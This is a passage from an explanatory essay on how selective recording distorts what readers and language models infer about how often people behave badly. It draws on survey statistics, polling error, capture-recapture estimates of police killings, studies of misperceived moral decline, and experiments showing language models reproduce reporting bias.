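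The name "missing at random" (MAR) is confusing because the condition doesn't require every act to have the same chance of being recorded. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* calls that stricter condition "missing completely at random" (MCAR). The villagers' letters would meet it if the villagers had written about every dealing and a flood had then destroyed letters regardless of their content.

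Data can be missing at random even when some acts are much more likely than others to be recorded. Suppose a calendar gives the dates of all 1,000 dealings in the village, but only the letters describe what happened. People drink on Sundays, and 10% of the 200 Sunday dealings are wrongs. Of the 800 dealings on other days, 2.5% are wrongs. The villagers have more time to write on Sundays, so they describe one in five Sunday dealings and one in twenty of the others. On any given day, they are no more likely to describe a wrong than a decent dealing. The letters therefore contain 4 wrongs among 40 Sunday dealings and 1 among 40 others, or 6.25% overall. A reader with the calendar can apply the 10% rate to all 200 Sunday dealings and the 2.5% rate to the other 800, and get the correct total of 40 wrongs, or 4%.

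If the villagers were also more likely to write about a wrong than about a decent dealing on the same day, the calendar wouldn't be enough. The data would then be missing not at random, meaning that whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything the analyst knows. Most of the selection described so far is probably of this kind, since people write about an act partly because it was shocking or shameful. A reader can't tell from the letters alone whether it is, because he would have to know what happened in the dealings nobody described.

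### Two million voters

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the difference between a sample's average and the average of the whole population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much values vary across the population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between each member's value and whether that member is in the sample. It is zero if being in the sample is unrelated to the value.

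In the village example, each wrong counts as 1 and each decent dealing as 0, so the average is the share of wrongs. The letters cover 2% of dealings, so the square root is exactly 7. The standard deviation is about 0.196 and the correlation about 0.262. Multiplying the three gives 0.36, the gap between the true 4% and the 40% in the letters.

The formula is only algebra, so it holds for any sample whose entries are accurate. But an analyst cannot calculate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample has no data on the people who were left out. The analyst therefore cannot use the formula to calculate the error and subtract it.

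Meng applied the formula to the American presidential election of 2016. He guessed that all the polls together had collected answers from up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If half of the voters supported Donald Trump, and 0.95% of his supporters answered the polls compared with 1.05% of everyone else, the polls would show his support at 47.5%, 2.5 points too low. The correlation is only about −0.005, yet the 2.3 million answers would be no more accurate on average than a random sample of about 400 people. An analyst who treated them as a random sample would claim a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point.

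Meng estimated the −0.005 from that election by comparing the results in each state with answers to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey. The survey had too few Trump supporters in almost every state, and the correlations centred close to that figure. For Hillary Clinton's supporters, they centred around zero.

The figure of 400 is an illustration, not an estimate of how accurate the published polls were. It is based on the assumption that Trump supporters avoided all polls about as much as they avoided this survey. Meng also used the raw answers because he wanted to study who responded, whereas pollsters usually adjust the answers to match the population.

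The formula also shows when a large sample helps. The square root is about 10 when the sample covers 1% of the population, 1 when it covers half, and 0.5 when it covers 80%. Meng compares a government file that covers 80% of a population with a survey that contacts 1% of it and gets answers from 60% of those people. The file is more accurate unless its correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's.

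Accuracy here depends on the fraction of the population covered, not the number of people. A sample of half of all eligible American voters would contain about 115 million people, but with a correlation of 0.05 between being in the sample and the quantity being measured, it would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400. Similarly, a trillion words of web text describes only a minute fraction of what people did.

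### Between 1% and 99%

A reader can calculate limits on the true share of unkind acts without assuming anything about the unrecorded ones. Suppose people record 2% of all acts, and half of the recorded acts are unkind. Then recorded unkind acts make up 1% of all acts, and recorded kind acts make up another 1%. The remaining 98% could all be kind or all be unkind, so the true share of unkind acts is between 1% and 99%.

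The economist Charles Manski developed this approach. Dominitz and Manski apply it to election polls in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024). The distance between the limits equals the share of the population that is missing, so collecting more answers at the same response rate doesn't bring them closer.

One of their examples is a *New York Times* and Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 took part, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among those who chose one of the two candidates, 54.4% preferred Trump to Joe Biden. With no assumption about the people who didn't answer, Trump's true share could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. The published margin of error was 2.8 points because it covered only chance variation from sampling.

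Dominitz and Manski show that a pollster who knows nothing about the missing voters can minimize the worst possible error by reporting the midpoint between the limits. In this poll the midpoint is almost exactly 50%, with an error of up to about 49 points. Any poll with so few responses would have nearly the same midpoint, whatever the respondents said.

Nobody thinks that everyone who ignored the call supported the same candidate, so these limits are much wider than the range anyone should believe. They are useful for separating what the answers establish from what the pollster assumes, because any narrower range depends on an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

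A modest assumption can narrow the range considerably. Suppose half the acts in the record are unkind, and a reader is confident that unkind acts are between 1 and 20 times as likely to be recorded as kind ones. Dividing the recorded odds of 1 to 1 by those ratios puts the true share of unkind acts between about 5% and 50%. That range is still wide, but someone who disagrees with it can see which assumption to dispute.

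### Correlations that aren't there

Selection can also make two unrelated things look related. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, of whom 10% are prominent and 10% have done something scandalous. Prominent people are as likely as anyone else to have done something scandalous. The local newspaper writes about people because they are prominent, because of a scandal, or occasionally for some other reason.

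| Person | Number in town | Chance of appearing | Number in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent, with a scandal | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| Prominent, without one | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Obscure, with a scandal | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Obscure, without one | 8,100 | 1% | 81 |

Among people in the newspaper, 14% of the prominent ones and 85% of the obscure ones have done something scandalous. A reader would conclude that obscure people behave much worse, although the rate in the whole population is 10% for both groups. The gap appears because prominent people can also get into the newspaper by opening a school, while obscure people rarely get in without a scandal. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

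The comparison is misleading because a scandal makes an obscure person 50 times as likely to appear in the newspaper, but a prominent person only 1.5 times as likely. If it multiplied both groups' chances by the same number, the newspaper would exaggerate the odds of scandal equally for both, and a comparison of those odds would be fair. The same condition applies to comparing two decades of letters.

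Cyc's conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous is an extreme example of this kind of false correlation. To learn whether two traits go together, a reader therefore has to ask whether either trait affects who gets recorded.

### Weighting by the reporting rate

A reader who knows the reporting rates can correct for the selection by dividing the number of recorded acts of each kind by the reporting rate for that kind. A decent dealing in the village has a 1 in 80 chance of getting into a letter, so the 12 in the letters give an estimate of 960. A wrong has a 1 in 5 chance, so the 8 recorded wrongs give an estimate of 40. This method is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and in this case it gives the correct totals.

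The method fails for acts that are never recorded. If nobody writes about what happens between husbands and wives, there is no entry to multiply, and the corrected total will omit those acts without any sign that they are missing.

Very low reporting rates also make the estimate less reliable. If the reader assumes villagers mention one decent dealing in 40 instead of one in 80, he will estimate 480 decent dealings instead of 960, and the share of wrongs will come out at 7.7% instead of 4%. Chance also matters more, because each extra letter about a decent dealing adds 80 dealings to the estimate. Meng warns that the method is extremely sensitive to errors in these rates, and that in most large collections of data nobody knows the rates even approximately.

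Pollsters use a version of weighting that doesn't require them to know everyone's chance of responding. If young people make up 20% of the population but 10% of the respondents, each young respondent counts double. A review of polling that Dominitz and Manski quote says this easily corrects for differences between groups, but not for differences within them. If young people who distrust the government are less likely to answer than other young people, doubling the weight of all young respondents still leaves distrustful young people underrepresented among the young. Dominitz and Manski add that weighting can even increase the error when nothing is known about why people don't respond.

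Weighting is most useful when someone has measured the reporting rates separately, as researchers did for protests by comparing newspapers with police lists. Applying a measured rate to another place or time is riskier, because the reader has to assume that people chose what to record in the same way in both cases.

### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a method for data that are missing not at random. A standard use is to study women's wages, which researchers can observe only for women who have jobs. Women who could earn little may be more likely to stay at home, so the average wage of those who work may overstate what women in general could earn.

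Heckman's model has two equations. The first predicts whether a woman works, using information about women with and without jobs. The second predicts her wage. The model allows the unmeasured influences on the two to be correlated, because a woman's ambition, for example, might affect both. The researcher uses the first equation to calculate a correction for each working woman, which is larger for women who seemed unlikely to work. Adding this correction to the wage equation accounts for the working women not being a random group.

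The method works best with a factor that affects whether a person is in the data but doesn't affect what is being studied. In the village, this might be distance to the post office. Suppose households near it describe half of their dealings in letters, and 6% of those are wrongs. Distant households describe only one dealing in 50, and 40% of those are wrongs. If living near the post office makes no difference to how people treat each other, the gap must come from what they choose to write about. The letters from nearby households should be the better guide, because they leave out less.

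Even without Heckman's model, this comparison narrows the limits on the true share of wrongs. Half of the nearby households' dealings are in their letters, so the true share is between 3% and 53%. From the distant households' letters alone, we could conclude only that it is between 0.8% and 98.8%.

To narrow a range to a single number, Heckman's model also needs assumptions about the unmeasured influences, usually that they follow a bell-shaped curve. We can't use the record to check this for the people it leaves out. Without something like the post office, the answer may depend almost entirely on the assumed curve. And if the post office is next to the inn, the people who live nearby may really be treated differently, which would make the correction wrong.

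The model also requires some information about everyone who could have been in the record, so a historian could use it with a list of households but not with letters alone.

### Two lists of the same events

Two incomplete lists can reveal roughly how many events are missing from both. Suppose one list contains 200 events, another contains 150, and 30 events are on both. The second list includes 30 of the 200 events on the first, or 15%. If it also includes 15% of all events, its 150 entries imply a total of 1,000. The calculation is

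total = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

Together, the two lists contain 320 different events, so 680 are on neither. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and count how many of the next catch are marked.

The calculation assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other event to be on the second. This is often untrue, because sensational events tend to get onto both lists. Suppose there are 1,000 events, 100 sensational and 900 dull, and each list independently includes 80% of the sensational ones and 10% of the dull ones. Each list then has 170 events, and 73 are on both, 64 of them sensational. The formula gives a total of about 396, less than half the true number. Applying it separately to each group would give the correct totals of 100 and 900, but only if the researcher could tell the groups apart and the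 assumption held within each.

This problem arose with killings by police in the United States. The Bureau of Justice Statistics compared its own database of deaths during arrest with the FBI's homicide reports for 2003 to 2009 and 2011. The Bureau's database contained 3,620 killings, the FBI's reports contained 3,385, and 1,681 were in both. The simple formula gives a total of about 7,290. The Bureau did the calculation separately for various subgroups and arrived at 7,427, which meant that 28% of the killings were in neither source.

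Lum and Ball (2015) argued in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* that this total was probably too low. In 26 states, the Bureau's database relied entirely on the news media to identify killings. A killing that reporters covered was probably also more likely to be reported to the FBI, so the two lists would overlap more than by chance.

Two lists provide only three numbers (the events on the first list only, on the second only, and on both), too few to estimate both the total and how strongly the lists depend on each other. Three lists provide seven, just enough to estimate the total and the dependence between each pair if the researcher assumes no further dependence shared by all three. Lum and Ball had only two American lists, so they used estimates of dependence from Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had at least three lists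 of killings. Depending on the country, 68% to 93% of the pairs of lists overlapped more than they would have by chance.

With this correction, the American total rose to about 10,000, and the share on neither list rose from 28% to 47%. The new figure assumes that American lists depend on each other about as much as lists from countries with armed conflicts. Lum and Ball considered the Colombian data especially comparable, because one list came from the police and another from media and non-governmental reports. The total also covers only the roughly 70% of places that reported any data.

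Later evidence supports the view that the government's lists missed a great many killings. According to O'Connor, the Bureau found in 2016 that using media reports doubled the count from earlier government efforts. Even lists based on the news were incomplete. A program that O'Connor and his collaborators built to search news articles found 39 people missing from the *Guardian*'s database of people killed by police.

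An estimate can be imprecise even when it combines several sources. Lum, Price and colleagues (2010) combined several sources on violence in Casanare, a region of Colombia, and estimated 5,832 killings between 1998 and 2007, with a 95% interval of 3,822 to 9,332. Like weighting, the method can't reveal killings that had no chance of getting onto any list.

Turning such totals into a base rate also requires a count of the other acts. Governments and human rights groups list killings because each one matters to them, and many of the victims can be matched by name across lists. Nobody keeps two independent lists of acts like returning a borrowed ladder, so for most everyday behaviour a researcher would have to ask or observe a random sample of people.

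## How readers misjudge people from what they read

A reader of the villagers' letters has no second list to compare them with, but could still allow for what they leave out. According to one argument in economics, a rational reader would do this, and people who expected that would leave out very little. In experiments, however, many people don't allow for missing evidence even when they know the rule used to select what they see. Surveys have also found that people make large mistakes about how others behave and feel.

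### Why silence should be bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose each job applicant has a certificate with a mark from 1 to 10, every mark is equally common, and an employer pays people according to the mark he expects them to have. Applicants can choose whether to show their certificates, but they can't forge them.

If nobody showed a certificate, the employer would expect a mark of 5.5 from everyone, so anyone with a 6 or better would gain by showing theirs. The remaining applicants would have marks from 1 to 5, and the employer would expect a 3 from them. Applicants with a 4 or a 5 would then gain by showing theirs, which would lower the average among the rest to 2. The 3s would show theirs next, then the 2s. Only applicants with a 1 would have nothing to gain, so the employer could infer that anyone who showed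 nothing had a 1.

This works because the employer knows that every applicant has a certificate. Suppose a fire had destroyed half the certificates, regardless of the mark. A perfectly rational employer would then expect about 4.6 from anyone who showed nothing, and anyone who still had a certificate with a 4 or lower would do better to hide it. Likewise, a neighbour who writes nothing about the beating may have nothing to disclose because he didn't see it.

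The argument's other assumptions also fail for ordinary writing about other people. Showing a certificate takes no effort, but writing a letter takes time. A letter may also repeat a false rumour, whereas the employer can trust a certificate. He knows too that every applicant wants to seem good. A reader may not know whether the neighbour is the woman's friend or her enemy, and so can't tell whether he is silent out of kindness or because he had nothing bad to report. And an employer notices when an applicant hands him no certificate, but someone reading the villagers' letters can't see that they leave out 980 dealings.

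Of the 980 dealings in the village that nobody mentioned, only 32 (3.3%) were wrongs, compared with 40% of the dealings described in the letters. A reader who thought about the missing dealings would need to conclude that they were much better than the ones he had read about.

### Numbers that people know are missing

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the disclosure argument with a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback.

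Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld. In the certificate example, if the employer keeps expecting a 3 from people who show nothing, applicants with a 1 or a 2 can withhold their certificates and he will overpay them.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) studied people who knew exactly how a computer chose what to show them. The computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start, and Enke paid them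 for accuracy.

In one task, participants who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, and such numbers average 70, so the best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. Participants answered 119 on average. A control group that saw the same four numbers and two 70s answered 110 on average.

Enke also worked out which rule best fitted each person's answers to eight such tasks. Of the 224 people who did the main version or one of two variants, 150 were not approximately rational. Of these, 51 answered almost exactly as if the hidden numbers didn't exist. This is an extreme case of selection neglect, which means treating the evidence one sees as a random sample. Most of the others were inconsistent from task to task, but they also tended to err toward ignoring the hidden numbers.

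Many of Enke's participants seem not to have thought about the hidden numbers. Arithmetic doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty, since almost 80% answered correctly when Enke asked them directly what numbers above or below 100 would average. On a scale where 0 is the rational answer and 1 is the answer that ignores the hidden numbers completely, the average answer scored 0.5. It fell to 0.3 when the instructions and the screen included a hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown. People also made smaller errors when the visible numbers were easier to average, although the hidden ones were no easier to work out.

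Feedback on six earlier tasks made no difference in Enke's experiment, which seems to conflict with what Jin and colleagues found. Silence may have been easier to notice in Jin's game, where the sender either disclosed the information or said nothing. Enke's participants always had other numbers to look at, just as someone reading a letter has other events to read about.

People can make the same mistake when they learn from others' successes. In *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), participants in an investment game showed strong selection neglect when learning from the results of other people's investments. The error was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This makes sense if sophisticated investors avoid bad projects, because an onlooker then sees mostly good results and overestimates projects in general.

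Most readers have less information than the people in these experiments. A newspaper doesn't explain how it chooses stories or later report what happened in all the homes it didn't write about. But averaging numbers on a screen is very different from judging people, so the experiments can't show how badly readers misjudge others.

### How many people post abuse

Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) compared Kumar and colleagues' count of abusive Reddit accounts with what people believe. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, they described Kumar's study to American adults and asked what share of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment in 18 months. Across three surveys, the average guess was 41%, but the measured share was 3.1%.

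In one of the surveys, participants also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, although another study had found that only 8.5% had. They guessed that 37% had shared at least ten false articles, but the measured figure was below 0.5%.

The size of the error about Reddit depends greatly on what counts as severely toxic. The program that labelled the comments scores each one by the share of people likely to find it severely toxic. The 3.1% includes only accounts with a comment that scored at least 90%. Lee and colleagues repeated the count with lower cut-offs.

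| Lowest score that counts | Accounts with at least one such comment | Gap from the average guess |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1% | 38 points |
| 80% | 13.9% | 28 points |
| 70% | 20.6% | 21 points |
| 60% | 29.4% | 12 points |
| 50% | 33.1% | 8 points |

At every cut-off for toxicity, people overestimated the share of Reddit accounts that had posted toxic comments. Their average guess was 13 times the true figure at the strictest cut-off, but only 1.25 times at the loosest. They had read the strict definition. In another survey, participants were good at identifying which of 20 sample comments the program had labelled severely toxic, yet 177 of the 185 still overestimated the share of accounts. But half of the 20 comments were toxic, and the toxic ones may have been easy to tell from the rest. When people guessed about Reddit as a whole, they could still have been thinking of every rude comment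 they had seen.

Lee and colleagues also asked what share of all Reddit comments the abusive accounts had written. In the first survey the average guess was 38%, close to the true 33%. The researchers suggest that people may see about as much toxic content as they expect, but attribute it to too many users. This doesn't follow, because the 33% includes everything those accounts wrote, and only 2% to 3% of that was toxic. The same participants had guessed that about 38% of accounts were abusive, and anyone who assumed that all accounts write equally often would give the same answer to both questions. The answers therefore suggest that people overlook how much a few accounts write, but they don't suggest that people know how much abuse there is.

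To test the effect of correcting this mistake, Lee and colleagues told a randomly chosen group the true figures and had another group read about the history of Reddit. Those who learned the figures felt more positive and saw less moral decline among their fellow citizens, but they were no less cynical about people in general and no more trusting of human nature.

### Whether people used to be kinder

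From 1949 to 2019, American pollsters asked 177 questions about whether other people's morality had changed. On 84% of those questions, most people said it had declined. Mastroianni and Gilbert collected these results in *The illusion of moral decline* (2023) and found much the same pattern in 59 other countries. In their own surveys, Americans rated people in 2020 as less kind, honest, nice and good than people in 2010, and people in 2010 as less so than people in 2000.

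Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked for questions about the present that pollsters had asked at least twice, ten or more years apart, such as "Were you treated with respect all day yesterday?" They found 107, which about 4.5 million people had answered between 1965 and 2020. If people's behaviour had been getting steadily worse, the answers should have got worse too. Mastroianni told the Harvard Gazette, in *Moral breakdown is a fake problem* (2023), that none of the questions showed a meaningful change over time.

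These answers are also people's accounts of each other, but a constant bias would not affect the trend, just as it would not affect a comparison between letters from two different decades. The trend could still be wrong if people's standards changed along with their behaviour. A man who expects little courtesy might say that everyone treated him with respect, even if the same treatment would have offended his grandfather.

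Experimental games avoid this problem because researchers can count how often players cooperate. According to PsyPost's *Psychologists have identified a pervasive illusion that has existed for at least* (2023), earlier researchers had found that cooperation in these games rose by about 10 percentage points over roughly six decades. Mastroianni and Gilbert offered participants a bonus for estimating this change correctly, but the participants guessed that cooperation had fallen by about 10 points. The earlier researchers' analysis covered 511 experiments, though people may behave differently in a laboratory than at home.

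Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the belief in moral decline with two biases. People mostly hear about the bad things that others do, and their memories of bad things fade more than their memories of good ones. Both biases are needed because hearing mostly bad news would, alone, make every decade look equally bad.

Suppose someone hears about 60 bad acts and 40 good ones every year. After twenty years, he remembers a quarter of the bad acts and half of the good ones from a given year, which leaves 15 bad and 20 good. Bad acts make up 60% of what he has heard this year but only 43% of what he remembers from twenty years ago, so he will think people have become worse, although nothing has changed.

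If this explanation is right, people should see less decline in those they know well, whom they don't have to judge from the news. They should also see less decline across the years before they were born, which they can't remember. Mastroianni and Gilbert report that in these cases the belief in decline weakened, disappeared or reversed. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* describes an independent replication of one of these studies and gives the original study the highest possible score for replicability.

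Faded memories may be only part of the explanation. Participants also rated people in the year of their own birth more highly than people in the year they turned 20, though nobody remembers the year they were born. Perhaps they assumed that the decline they thought they had seen had begun earlier, or their parents had told them that people used to be better.

### How often other people are unhappy

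People often hide unhappiness, so selection can also make others' lives look better than they are. According to Medical Xpress (2010), the psychologist Alexander Jordan became interested in this when he noticed that some friends were upset after reading about their peers' apparently perfect lives on Facebook.

In *Misery Has More Company Than People Think* (Jordan, Monin and colleagues, 2011), participants said they kept their negative emotions more private than their positive ones. The researchers then asked people how many of their peers had the experiences those participants had described. People underestimated the number for negative experiences, but not for positive ones.

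Jordan and colleagues found that people underestimated negative emotions and overestimated positive ones even in peers they knew well. These errors were partly related to how much those peers suppressed their emotions.

People know that others hide unhappiness, because they do it themselves, yet they don't allow for this when they judge other people. According to the British Psychological Society, Jordan thinks this is probably part of a wider tendency to underestimate how much the situation affects other people's behaviour. For example, a man at a wedding may know that he is smiling only because of the occasion, but think that the woman next to him is smiling because she is happy with her life.

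*The Complex Misestimation of Others’ Emotions* (2025), a replication of two of the studies, found that people underestimate how common other people's emotions are but overestimate how intense they are. Selection could produce both errors. If a woman feels low most Mondays but mentions it only in the week her mother dies, her colleagues will think she is rarely unhappy but always severely unhappy when she is.

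### Could these just be careless answers?

Readers know that newspapers report unusual events, so someone who reads about a murder doesn't conclude that most of his neighbours are murderers. Some people correct for selection, and about a third of Enke's participants were approximately rational. People who believe in moral decline also make exceptions. In one survey, 59% of Americans said that the treatment of African Americans had improved. But readers who know that the news is unusual still don't know how unusual it is, and most of Enke's participants made mistakes even though they knew the exact selection rule.

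A more serious objection is that people may answer survey questions without much thought. Lee and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate small groups because they hedge towards the middle when they are unsure. Suppose four people in five have no idea how many Reddit accounts are abusive and say 50%, while the fifth says 5%. The average guess would be 41%, although nobody believed that figure. In Lee and colleagues' first survey, half of the guesses were 30% or lower, so most people didn't just say 50%. But half of the guesses about false news on Facebook were 50% or higher, so hedging could explain much of that error.

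Hedging can't easily explain the guesses about cooperation. Someone who didn't know whether cooperation had risen or fallen would have done best to guess that it hadn't changed, but participants guessed that it had fallen, even when they were paid for accuracy. Mastroianni and Gilbert found that paying for accuracy didn't remove the general belief in moral decline either. Hedging also doesn't easily explain why people underestimated common negative experiences but not positive ones. Enke's result is the most secure, because his control group had the same information about the hidden numbers and gave almost exactly the right answers.

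The surveys provide weaker evidence that what people read caused their mistakes, because nobody tracked what the participants had read. If seeing abuse on Reddit made people overestimate the number of abusive accounts, one might expect heavy users to make larger errors. Lee and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's accuracy and the time they spent on Reddit or social media in general. People who rarely used Reddit may have heard about its abuse in the news, but that is a guess.

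The belief in moral decline is weaker when people judge those they know well, so someone could think that society is getting worse and still trust his neighbours. This limits the harm that the mistake does in daily life, although knowing people well helps less when they hide what they feel. A historian reading the village letters lacks this protection, because he can know the villagers only through what people wrote about them.

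## What language models learn from the record

Nearly everything a language model can learn about how people behave comes from what somebody wrote. Adding more text of the same kind doesn't correct the bias in that record. The usual method of training also pushes the model towards reproducing the record, whether or not it matches how people behave.

### Predicting the next letter

In pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then applies a penalty of −log₂ of the probability assigned to the actual next word, and adjusts the model to make such penalties smaller. The penalty is one bit if that probability was 50%, and 6.6 bits if it was 1%.

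Suppose a model must predict whether the next village letter will describe a wrong or a decent dealing. Wrongs make up 40% of the dealings in the letters but 4% of the dealings in the village. A model that gives wrongs a 40% chance has an average loss of 0.97 bits per letter. A model that gives them a 4% chance is right about the village but has an average loss of 1.89 bits. Training reduces loss, so it would move the second model's estimate from 4% towards 40%.

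If kind i makes up a share qᵢ of the text and the model gives it probability mᵢ, then

average penalty = −(q₁ log₂ m₁ + q₂ log₂ m₂ + …)

The penalty is smallest when every mᵢ equals qᵢ. The extra penalty for any other set of probabilities is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between the two distributions. The base rates, pᵢ, don't appear in the formula, so a perfect predictor would reproduce how often things are recorded rather than how often they happen.

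However, the model predicts each word from the words before it. Suppose the training text also contains a survey's statement that 4% of the village's dealings were wrongs. A perfect predictor would then give wrongs a 40% chance when continuing a letter, but would still complete the survey's statement with "4%". The training method therefore implies that a model's text will resemble the kind of text it is continuing, not that the model must be mistaken about people.

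Selection therefore affects a model's output differently depending on how the model is used. If a user asks it to continue a letter, villagers should wrong each other as often in the continuation as they do in the letters. If the user asks how often villagers wrong each other, the answer might be based on the survey, the letters or a mixture of the two. If the user asks the model to act as a villager, its behavior will depend on how villagers behave in text that resembles the request. Most of the early experiments tested how models continue or score text.

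### The person is killed

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, used three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, to repeat Gordon and Van Durme's comparison of murder and breathing. They used American statistics to estimate how often events from blinking to being murdered occur in a person's lifetime. They then had the models complete sentences such as "The person is ...", and compared the models' scores for each verb with the estimates and with counts of similar phrases in web text.

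| Source | KL divergence from real frequencies |
|---|---|
| Counts of phrases in web text | 2.94 |
| RoBERTa | 3.08 |
| BERT | 3.77 |
| GPT-2 | 3.77 |

All three models' estimates were further from real frequencies than the raw counts. They were more accurate than the counts on some common acts, such as blinking and eating, but less accurate on thinking and breathing. They also gave rare events such as dying even more weight than the web text did.

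The errors seemed to depend on each model's training text. BERT's included Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people, and BERT greatly overestimated how often people die. RoBERTa was trained on web pages and overestimated newsworthy events such as murder and arrest. For "The person is ...", BERT's most likely verb was "killed", at 7.5%, just ahead of "married". For "The person ...", BERT gave "wins" 11.4% and "loses" 1.3%, the same imbalance that Gordon and Van Durme found in reports of races.

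A person breathes hundreds of millions of times and dies once, so no normal text could mention the two in proportion. The comparison with the raw counts is more informative than the size of the divergence, and RoBERTa differed little from those counts. Shwartz and Choi also point out that a model's scores aren't frequencies, though people often use them to judge what is plausible. Nothing in a short phrase like "The person is" leads a model to predict what people usually do rather than what people usually write next.

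The models' stories also mixed the dull and the sensational. Shwartz and Choi gave them the sentence "The man turned on the faucet" and asked for the result. The largest GPT-2 wrote that water began to flow in the bathtub when it used one method of choosing words, and that "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere" when it used another.

### Yellow bananas

These models were tiny by later standards, so researchers wanted to know whether larger ones would do better. They often tested this with the colours of objects, because people agree about them and can easily supply the right answers.

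In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours. Most people say bananas are typically yellow, but "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. Writers were also less likely to mention a colour when they could take it for granted. In the books, a colour came before about 6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and about 20% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. The colours language models gave for objects matched the text more closely than they matched people's answers. Training on pictures as well as text reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

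A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues ran the test on much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM (*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, 2022). The table shows how often each source gave the right colour for the 198 objects with one typical colour. "Examples" are solved questions that the researchers put before the real one.

| Source | Examples given | Correct |
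|---|---|---|
| Counts of phrases in books | – | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa | 0 | 42.9% |
| Smallest GPT-3 | 5 | 19.7% |
| Largest GPT-3 | 0 | 71.2% |
| Largest GPT-3 | 5 | 82.3% |
| Largest PaLM | 0 | 53.0% |
| Largest PaLM | 5 | 80.8% |

The largest models gave the right colour for an object nearly twice as often as counts of which colour word most often came before the object's name. Liu and colleagues examined ten answers from the largest PaLM that had been scored as wrong, and only one was clearly a mistake (it gave red as the colour of picnic baskets). Larger versions of PaLM matched people's judgements better and the counts slightly less well. For GPT-3, the match with the counts rose with size at first and then levelled off. The large models were therefore doing more than repeating the most frequent colour word.

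The wording of the question probably helped. Liu and colleagues asked the models to complete sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color ...", which calls for the typical color. They suggest that large models may have learned how writers use "most", since people are unlikely to write that most bananas are green. But RoBERTa ranked green first when given almost the same sentence, so the wording alone wasn't enough. Still, the largest PaLM improved from 53% to 81% when given five examples, which suggests that a model can do badly because it hasn't inferred what kind of answer is expected.

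Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they counted only neighbouring words in books, not in the models' actual training text. A longer passage might state outright that ripe bananas are yellow, and a large model might simply have memorised more such passages. This matters when applying the result to people, because somebody has probably written down the usual colour of every common fruit, but there is no such sentence about how often neighbours return ladders.

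### The nanny and the boy

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested something closer to human conduct, namely who does what to whom. They gave five models pairs of sentences and checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the more plausible one. The less plausible sentence was impossible in some pairs, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", and only unlikely in others, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

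When one sentence in a pair was impossible, the models correctly gave the other a higher probability in 93% to 98% of pairs. When swapping two people's roles made a sentence merely unlikely, the models were correct in 74% to 84% of pairs, compared with 95% for human raters and 50% for guessing. Larger models did better on these pairs, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), still scored below people. Only two of the five models gave "The principal scolded the child" a higher probability than "The child scolded the principal."

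Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation. People hardly ever write about laptops buying teachers, but they do write about a child scolding the principal, because it makes a better story than the usual case of the principal scolding a child. If the two appear about equally often in text, a model that matches the text will treat them as about equally likely.

A simpler explanation for some of the errors is that a sentence's probability depends heavily on its words. A sentence about milliners gets a low score because "milliner" is a rare word, even if the event is ordinary. For every model, a sentence's score was strongly related to the score of the same sentence with the roles reversed, whereas people's ratings showed no such relationship. Replacing words with near-synonyms also changed the scores a good deal. Reading a model's probability for a sentence as its estimate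 of how often the event happens would therefore be a mistake even if people reported events without bias.

### What captions leave out

Photo captions make it easier to trace a model's errors to gaps in the record. In a study of models trained on images and text, Kamath and colleagues looked for four things that people have little reason to mention: where objects are in relation to each other, how many there are, what came before or after, and what isn't there. Someone captioning a photograph of a dog and a cat, for example, wouldn't write "there are no parrots." In a huge collection of web captions, an estimated 0.2% described something as before or after an event, and 0.1% used "not" to describe the picture.

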